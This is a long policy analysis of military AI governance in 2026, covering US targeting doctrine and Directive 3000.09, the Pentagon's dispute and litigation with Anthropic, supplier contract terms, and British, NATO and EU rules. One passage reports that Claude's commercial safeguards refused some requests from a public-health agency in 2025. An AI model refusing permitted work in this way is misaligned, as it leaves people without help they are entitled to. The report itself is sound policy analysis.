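Doctrine, the military's official guidance on how to conduct operations, also contains rules for choosing targets. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on internal documents that revised US targeting doctrine. A second-hand account by the Russian outlet Life.ru, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), says the Pentagon expects AI to play a larger part in selecting targets. Its headline, roughly "The Pentagon will trust AI to choose targets for strikes in future wars", goes further. A larger part could mean anything from sorting images to recommending strikes, so the account is weak evidence that the Pentagon has given up human approval. It does suggest that AI's influence on targeting is growing where Directive 3000.09 is least useful.

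### The order to update the directive

NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive after that. The new text must "ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy. The order itself does not mention human judgment or direct the Pentagon to loosen or tighten the directive's weapon reviews.

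The Pentagon may have missed the September deadline or finished a text without releasing it. It could not easily hide a change to the directive from Congress, because a 2023 law, the defence act for fiscal year 2024, requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons.

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote a letter objecting to the short deadline (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that US forces depend on bases and flight routes in allied countries, and that a country might withdraw permission to use them after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had rushed into use.

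Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Another was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by AI targeting recommendations. Addressing that would take the directive well beyond its current text. Gallego's worry about a rushed update is reasonable, but the memorandum does not show that the update will be weak. A careful rewrite could fix the definitions and add a time limit to waivers.

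### Hegseth and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Basumallik and colleagues expect Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on speed to prevail when the Pentagon weighs the drawbacks of AI security rules against their benefits.

Hegseth has also reorganised the people who buy and use these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a July memo that created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to senior leadership. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters.

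The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and reach initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command requires legislation. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

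Under the memo, the command is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. A single headquarters could make safeguards easier to apply by training operators to one standard and collecting accident reports in one place. It could also become a powerful customer with an interest in quick approvals. Under the 2023 directive, the command could not approve its own autonomous weapons, because the under secretaries and the vice chairman make those decisions. An update to the directive could change that, so this is one of the first things to check in a new text.

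### What Congress requires, and what it may add

Congress has so far let the Pentagon decide the content of Directive 3000.09 but has required information about it. The Pentagon must brief committees on changes to the directive, and the defence act for fiscal year 2025 also requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the fiscal 2026 act extended the reporting requirement to legal reviews and requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length.

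Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if a waiver runs past its expected end. They recommend closing this gap, which could let a short emergency measure last for years. There may be a second gap. If the Barrier Removal Board used its own powers to waive part of the directive, the Pentagon could argue that it did not have to send a notice because the waiver was not made "under" the directive.

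The fiscal 2026 act also covers AI more generally. The Pentagon's new assessment team has until June 2027 to finish its framework for judging AI models, and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool for a small special operations unit might not qualify. A separate steering committee must propose policy for advanced AI by 31 January 2027, including ways to keep people making decisions. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed.

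The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go much further. On 10 June 2026 it finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would write rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and gives it more content. Covered systems would need:

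- supervision by human operators, who receive enough data to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that restores manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The records could be most useful after something goes wrong. If the drone destroyed a school bus, investigators could use them to see whether the detector had mistaken it for a launcher or an operator had marked the wrong vehicle. The draft would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so a unit in Europe could learn from a drone in Texas that almost attacked the wrong truck. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters.

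The committee would make the existing senior review a legal requirement, so the waiver board should be unable to waive it. It would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against a realistic enemy, in a year when the Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not.

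The Senate draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House draft is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures that identify which commander or operator is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack.

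In July 2026 both texts were still drafts with no legal force, and negotiators could change them substantially. Among other things, they would need to settle the emergency waiver. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside if the draft became law.

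## Can the company that supplies a model limit its military use?

A supplier can limit what a military does with its model only if the military agrees to the limit or the supplier keeps some control over the system. In 2026 the Pentagon rejected two limits from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and excluded the company from its supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, though the case continues. Other suppliers have signed contracts that allow all lawful uses. Some of those contracts include limits, but outsiders can't check whether anyone keeps to them.

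### Four ways to impose a limit

Suppliers have four main tools. A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a product. A contract can include the same promises, negotiated with one buyer. Technical restrictions, such as training the model to refuse or filtering requests, make the forbidden uses difficult. Finally, a supplier can refuse to sell.

Suppose a supplier forbids using its model to choose targets without human review. An officer gives the model a list of possible missile launchers, asks which to hit, and sends the answer straight to a drone. A policy or contract helps only if the supplier finds out, which is unlikely on a classified network. A filter might block the request, but it might also block an analyst who asks a similar question for a report.

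The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude as "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. The commercial version had stronger safeguards, which led it to refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

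A company that refuses to sell its model to the military doesn't need to monitor how the military uses it. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. But one company's refusal doesn't stop a competitor from building the same thing.

### What four suppliers' terms allow

The table compares the known terms for Pentagon work. Anthropic's terms are those in force in January 2026, as the California court recorded them. OpenAI (2026) published its red lines, and Google's wording comes from press reports, including one by The Next Web. The fourth supplier is SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok model. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about its recent AI contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use".

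| Supplier | Weapons | Surveillance | Foreign intelligence | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Analysis and some collection allowed | Contract only |
| OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance | No specific ban | Contract, and filters that OpenAI runs |
| Google | No autonomous weapons or target selection "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The same condition for domestic mass surveillance | No specific ban reported | Contract, with no right of veto |
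| SpaceX (xAI) | No limit disclosed | No limit disclosed | Lawful use allowed | Unknown |

None of these terms clearly forbids a model from proposing targets for a person to approve, which is how Maven works. The surveillance limits protect only people in the United States, or Americans.

OpenAI relies on technical control more than the others do. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that the company operates and updates, and not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Running only in the cloud makes a model harder to build into a weapon, although it could still send instructions over a data link. The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has no proof that the limits work.

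The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to existing law and oversight procedures. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that the agreement refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. If that is right, a later, weaker version of Directive 3000.09 would not apply to OpenAI's models. But the 2023 version already permits autonomous weapons after senior review, so keeping its terms would not ban them.

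Google's limits are looser. Under the reported wording, the system "should not be used for" the listed purposes without appropriate human oversight, which could be read as allowing mass surveillance if a person supervises it. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called Google's terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

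### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

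On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The California court later noted that using the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the supply-chain designation implied it was a danger to national security.

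Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

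Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

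The California case produced little evidence for Michael's worry about disruption, though the worry was understandable. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use in question. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, with the comment "we are very close here".

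### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The California case concerned section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the court ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. It also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process beforehand. The court set the designation aside but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes.

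The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and barring its use in defence work.

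The majority held that the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. They also rejected the free speech claim. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

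Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests deliberate subversion rather than a company openly enforcing a restriction in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters for every supplier because all developers shape their models through training. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If ordinary training counts as a risk of manipulation, a supplier's protection depends largely on the defense secretary's restraint.

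On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials supported a rehearing and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

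Even a complete victory in court might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because a court can remove the label without forcing the Pentagon to buy the product. In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The eight suppliers cleared in May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover networks that hold secret data, as well as the most highly classified systems. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* mentions no limit except lawful use. Some of the contracts were not yet finished that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

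Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight contracts and for any safeguards on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She had reason to ask, because OpenAI's published red lines look similar to the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But alongside its limits, OpenAI's contract also permits use for all lawful purposes, a standard Anthropic would not accept.

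Ordinary staff soon gained access to the new suppliers' models as well. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil added both models on 31 August.

### The two supplier clauses in NSPM-11

The White House's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, made part of the Pentagon's position a rule for other agencies. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), quotes two clauses aimed at suppliers.

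The memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. It allows changes that the government knows about and approves, so a supplier could fix a fault with permission, but could not switch off a model in the middle of an operation because it objected to the mission.

This clause restricts technical controls more than it restricts written promises. Claude Gov might have complied, since Anthropic had no access to it after deployment, according to the California court. OpenAI's cloud filters are harder to reconcile with the clause, because a company that can update a filter can presumably block a use. The government may have approved that arrangement, but then OpenAI's "full discretion" would depend on continued approval.

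The second clause directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can do this "for default", when the supplier has broken the contract, or "for convenience", when it hasn't. Crowell & Moring reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The quoted text is a little narrower, since one refusal during negotiations is hardly a repeated pattern. The memorandum's policies also forbid unlawful surveillance, so a company that refused to help with such surveillance could argue that it was following the policies. But the agency would decide first, and the company would probably have to challenge that decision in court.

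### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a software company is not accountable for military orders in the way commanders are. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he and Hegseth disagreed about whether a restriction in a contract takes any of those decisions away from it.

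A supplier could limit a model's military use in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Nobody would want to wait for an answer during a missile attack, but a contract could avoid the delay by exempting missile defence in advance. Anthropic's lawyer also pointed out at the May hearing that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

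Suppliers also claim to know where their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This supports a limit on weapons, at least until a better model passes realistic tests. But the Pentagon tests models too, and it knows more about the mission and the enemy. Technical knowledge supports the surveillance limit less, because Anthropic based that limit mainly on its view that the law had not kept up with AI. That view may be correct, but an AI company has no special authority to decide whether it is.

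Warren notes that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. The term "all lawful uses" therefore permits much that many people would object to. A supplier can restrict such uses until Congress acts, but its limits bind only its own customers, and it can drop them in the next negotiation. A statute would apply to every model, and its text would be public.

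The Pentagon's most practical argument is that it should not depend on one supplier. Michael said that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and a military with only one approved model is vulnerable to that supplier's bankruptcy or technical failure as well as its policies. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, accepted that Claude raised real concerns about supplier reliability, though it thought the measures against Anthropic had serious legal problems. Having eight suppliers reduces the risk, though excluding Anthropic did not add to that diversity. A choice of suppliers also weakens any one company's limits, because the Pentagon can take the work elsewhere.

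### A review body for government contracts

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes a seven-member body within the supplier to review its contracts with armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. The body would have four members from the company's AI research division, two from the division that sells to governments, and one independent expert.

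The body would apply two standards. The first requires human control over each decision to use force, except in defending against incoming weapons. This standard is stricter than Directive 3000.09. It would rule out a drone that searches a valley and chooses which launchers to attack, and software that produces targets too quickly for people to evaluate, even if someone formally approves each one. The second standard forbids using bulk data to profile people who are not already specific subjects of an investigation.

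Contracts that might breach either standard would need review before signing, normally within ten business days. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the planned uses were lawful. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance with the weapons standard.

The review body could not block a contract, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive had overruled it, which could embarrass managers. The company would also have to give these staff 30 days' notice before abolishing the body. But the public would not automatically see the report, and lawyers' confidentiality would protect the body's discussions. An outside body with security clearances could give Congress more independent evidence, though it would need the government's cooperation to see how the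 military uses the models.

The framework also requires the company to keep the power to monitor and suspend the riskiest uses. A power to suspend them without prior government approval would conflict with NSPM-11's first supplier clause. A company that adopted the whole framework might therefore have to give up the contracts the framework was meant to govern.

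## What do Britain, NATO and other US allies require?

Britain's defence ministry has one rulebook for all its AI, from personnel software to weapons. It requires staff to label AI-made documents, record where data came from and test each system, but it only recommends that an expert check the outputs behind important decisions. The ministry concedes that it cannot yet meet all of its requirements. NATO's principles leave enforcement to the member states, and the European Union's AI law exempts systems used only for military purposes.

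### The British rulebook

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, binds all the ministry's staff throughout a system's life, from the first research to disposal. It is internal policy, so the ministry can rewrite it without Parliament's approval. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice.

JSP 936 covers image recognition for surveillance, software that suggests courses of action, and language models in personnel work. A British version of Maven would therefore face checks that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not impose on the American one. Common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot are exempt if their output carries little risk, though users are still responsible for checking it.

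The rules implement five principles the ministry adopted in 2022. For the launcher detector from the earlier example, "human-centricity" would mean assessing its effects on everyone involved, including people living near a suspected launcher. "Responsibility" would mean naming who is accountable for its data, design and use. "Understanding" would require operators to know its limits, such as poor performance in snow. "Bias and harm mitigation" would include looking for skewed data, such as training images in which every launcher stands in a desert. "Reliability" would mean that the detector works in its intended conditions, copes with unexpected inputs and resists tampering.

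The ministry keeps no list of banned systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does, and that developers can probably modify most concepts to keep them under "meaningful human control". The withdrawn US framework of 2024 banned some uses outright. An inspector can check a ban fairly easily, whereas the British approach requires someone to judge each system separately.

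### Who approves a system?

Each use of AI needs an ethical risk rating that combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who makes the decision.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
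| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

JSP 936 requires special attention to novel or contentious applications of AI and to AI that contributes to the use of physical force. Teams must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit when the risk is serious enough to need a decision at the highest level.

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so it could hide a weak human review. Suppose a team decides that its launcher detector would pose a severe risk by itself, but only a moderate one if an analyst checks every alarm. The Army, rather than a top civil servant, would then decide whether to approve the detector. If the analyst has ten seconds per alarm and accepts nearly all of them, the true risk is still close to severe, but nobody senior has approved it.

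Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists officers in 17 bodies, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the steel company Sheffield Forgemasters. The officers arrange training, procedures and ways to escalate problems, but they do not test or certify systems. The Army's yearly statement can therefore show that the Army has a process for checking AI, but it is weak evidence that any particular detector works.

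### What is compulsory and what is only recommended?

JSP 936 makes much of the work on data and testing compulsory. Its wording on expert review is weaker.

| Subject | Staff must | Staff should |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | State on any document or image that AI helped to produce it | Give whoever owns the risk of a high-risk product details of how developers built and tested the AI |
| Data | Record its provenance from collection until it enters the AI; keep separate sets for training, testing and independent verification | Collect the verification data separately where possible |
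| Testing | Test across all intended conditions, including rare cases, and show safe behaviour outside them | Show that the tests covered enough |
| Updates | Retest old and new behaviour after retraining | – |
| Advice from AI | – | Identify other sources of information and their provenance |
| Use | Monitor performance, and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
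| Human control | State for each agreed use where people are involved and who is accountable | – |

The provenance rule would have helped with Building 14, the barracks that became a school, by preserving the date the photograph was taken. It would not have required anyone to reject a photograph for being too old.

The ministry sets no general limit on errors. Teams must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a degree of confidence that fits the risk. Where AI replaces a person or older software, they may be able to argue that the new system is no riskier than the old one. That argument works well for planning a lorry's route, but for choosing military targets it would require a record of how often human staff chose wrongly, which an army may not have.

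JSP 936 accepts that an individual output may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish how well a system performs overall. This approach is reasonable for a detector that scans thousands of images, but less helpful to a commander who wants to know why the software marked one lorry.

Under the British rules, a team could skip the expert check on a risky output without breaching a compulsory requirement, but it would still have to show that people control the system. The main standard is "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander who studied a valley before launching a drone to search it might satisfy both. The team must also write down in advance who does what, and review this if the system's use changes. After an accident, an investigator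 could compare the written plan with what people did.

### An aim not yet met

The ministry's cover note calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply, though the note sets no deadline. Teams can also tailor the rules where compliance is impossible, provided they assess and manage the added risk.

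The guidance in Part 2, which the ministry planned to write during 2024, is harder to assess. It includes the toolkit for rating ethical risks, but *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI developers, describes it as unavailable to the general public. *The UK's AI Principles*, a companion page, recommends its five-question primer as a starting point. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a severe risk, but not how staff decide which risks are severe. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has produced a practitioner's handbook that builds on JSP 936. When the law firm Burges Salmon described it, the part on law, ethics and governance was unfinished.

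In its October 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence called its adoption of responsible AI "formative". More than half of its organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, though all of them named a shortage of qualified staff as their biggest difficulty. The ministry concluded that oversight matched the amount of AI in use, but it relied on the organisations' own statements and gave no figures for how many systems they had rated, changed or stopped.

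The ministry began discussing a revision of its policy soon afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a meeting on 3 December with outside experts, who can advise the ministry but not veto its decisions. Panel members warned that AI might leave people fewer chances to influence a result, and called for ways "for the human to disagree with the machine". They also wanted future doctrine to track cases where several AI systems inform a series of small decisions. For example, one tool might translate an intercept, another link it to a building and a third rank the building as a target. An officer who reviews only the ranking might not learn that the translation was doubtful.

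Alex Blanchard of the peace research institute SIPRI told the panel that false information from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard concluded that safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. This test is more useful than asking whether someone is formally in the loop, but it relies entirely on the user. Better data could stop many false outputs from reaching the user.

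On 10 June 2026 the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence wrote to all staff promising a new strategic approach to AI and a legal and ethical framework for its use. The letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), also announced work with Britain's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate any model quickly for any task. Most of the letter is about speed. It urges staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". "Scepticism" here probably means reluctance to try the tools, but the letter does not distinguish this from the degree of scepticism reviewers need about what the tools produce.

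JSP 936 is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so the November 2024 edition was due for review by the end of 2026. No later edition was known as of early December 2026.

### AI in British intelligence reports

On paper, Britain's labelling rule is broader than the withdrawn American warning on AI-only reports. JSP 936 requires a label on any product developed with AI, so a report on the foreign brigade would need one even if an analyst had rewritten half of it. The ministry followed its own rule in the foreword to JSP 936, which discloses that AI helped to write it.

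The exemption for low-risk office tools may weaken the label, and so may a lack of records. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request showed the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track AI use in policy documents. Without a central record, nobody can easily find the documents that should have had a label. Intelligence staff may keep better records than the staff who write policy documents.

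British intelligence analysts also have common standards for all their work, including a "probability yardstick" much like the scale in the US Directive 203. But "likely" means 55 to 75 percent in Britain and 55 to 80 percent in the United States, so a model that learned from both countries' reports could confuse the two ranges.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examines how to present AI-supported judgments to ministers and other senior readers. The security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, did the study for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government. The researchers found AI valuable for handling large amounts of information, but warned that it can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work.

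The researchers recommended presenting the technical information in layers. The main text should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request. For the brigade report, the first layer might state that an attack is likely and that software drafted the analysis. The second might explain how often that software leaves out contrary evidence. A minister would need to know to ask for the second layer, which is one reason the researchers also recommended training for decision-makers, along with optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. They also proposed formal accreditation for AI systems used in assessment, but none of these recommendations is binding.

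The need for such guidance is growing. The June 2026 letter created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, and the first of its four areas of work is AI that combines intelligence from many sources "with a high degree of assurance". The UK Ministry of Defence does not say in the letter what counts as a high degree.

### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain is also building a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes a hypothetical attack in which a ship detects enemy drones and sends the data automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

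The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out for companies what the ministry wants from this network. The software must automatically identify possible targets, present them to users and keep source information traceable. The ministry also asks companies how they would provide an "auditable record of the digital decision chain". In one scenario, human operators validate the AI's outputs and check that they comply with the rules of engagement.

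One requirement in the ministry's challenge book is that humans stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that people assist while something else decides. The ministry almost certainly meant that the AI should assist, since the rest of the document has people authorising actions. But a supplier could design a screen around the literal wording, so the sentence should be corrected before it reaches a contract. The challenge book is an invitation to industry and does not bind anyone.

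*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If each target took five minutes to review, the work would take 250 hours a day and need more than 30 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. An army could employ that many reviewers, but only if it planned for them when it bought the software. RUSI recommends clear frameworks for human control and accountability in automated targeting, and says such human and organisational questions get far less attention than the technology.

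In August 2026 Britain's new government signed a deal to train British military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. They argue that rapid investment could undermine security unless testing is mandatory and forces are more open about how they use AI. JSP 936 already makes much testing compulsory, but outsiders have little way to tell whether teams run the tests, so openness might do more good than further testing rules.

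### NATO's principles and review board

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021, as part of the alliance's AI strategy:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways
- bias mitigation

NATO's AI principles are political commitments. They set no error rates or deadlines, and a member that ignored them would not face a court or a penalty. Britain describes its own five principles as closely aligned with NATO's.

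NATO also has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which brings together experts from member countries. In early 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it aimed to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence said the standard was still being developed, and it is unclear whether the board has finished it since. Member states would still have to decide whether to make certification a condition of buying or using a system.

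A common certificate would be most useful when allies share targets. Britain wants its Digital Targeting Web to send targeting data directly to allied weapons through NATO standards, and to receive allied data. Suppose a British gun crew receives a launcher's coordinates from another country's detector. The crew can't find out in a few seconds whether anyone tested that detector in snow. JSP 936 requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI and its data meet British policy, so someone would have to check the detector before the operation. A certificate that listed the tested conditions would make that check much easier.

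### The EU exemption and other allies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. EU law leaves national security to the member states. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so if a police force began using an army's face-recognition system, the Act would cover the police's use of it. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar exemption for systems used only for defence or national security.

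Armies in the EU therefore depend on national rules and international law. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) lists France and Japan with Britain and the United States among the countries that have adopted national principles. Japan's defence ministry also issued guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the equipment it develops. Under these guidelines, project staff classify equipment as high or low risk. High-risk equipment goes through a review of law and policy, which includes human involvement, and then a technical review.

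### Putting the rules into contracts

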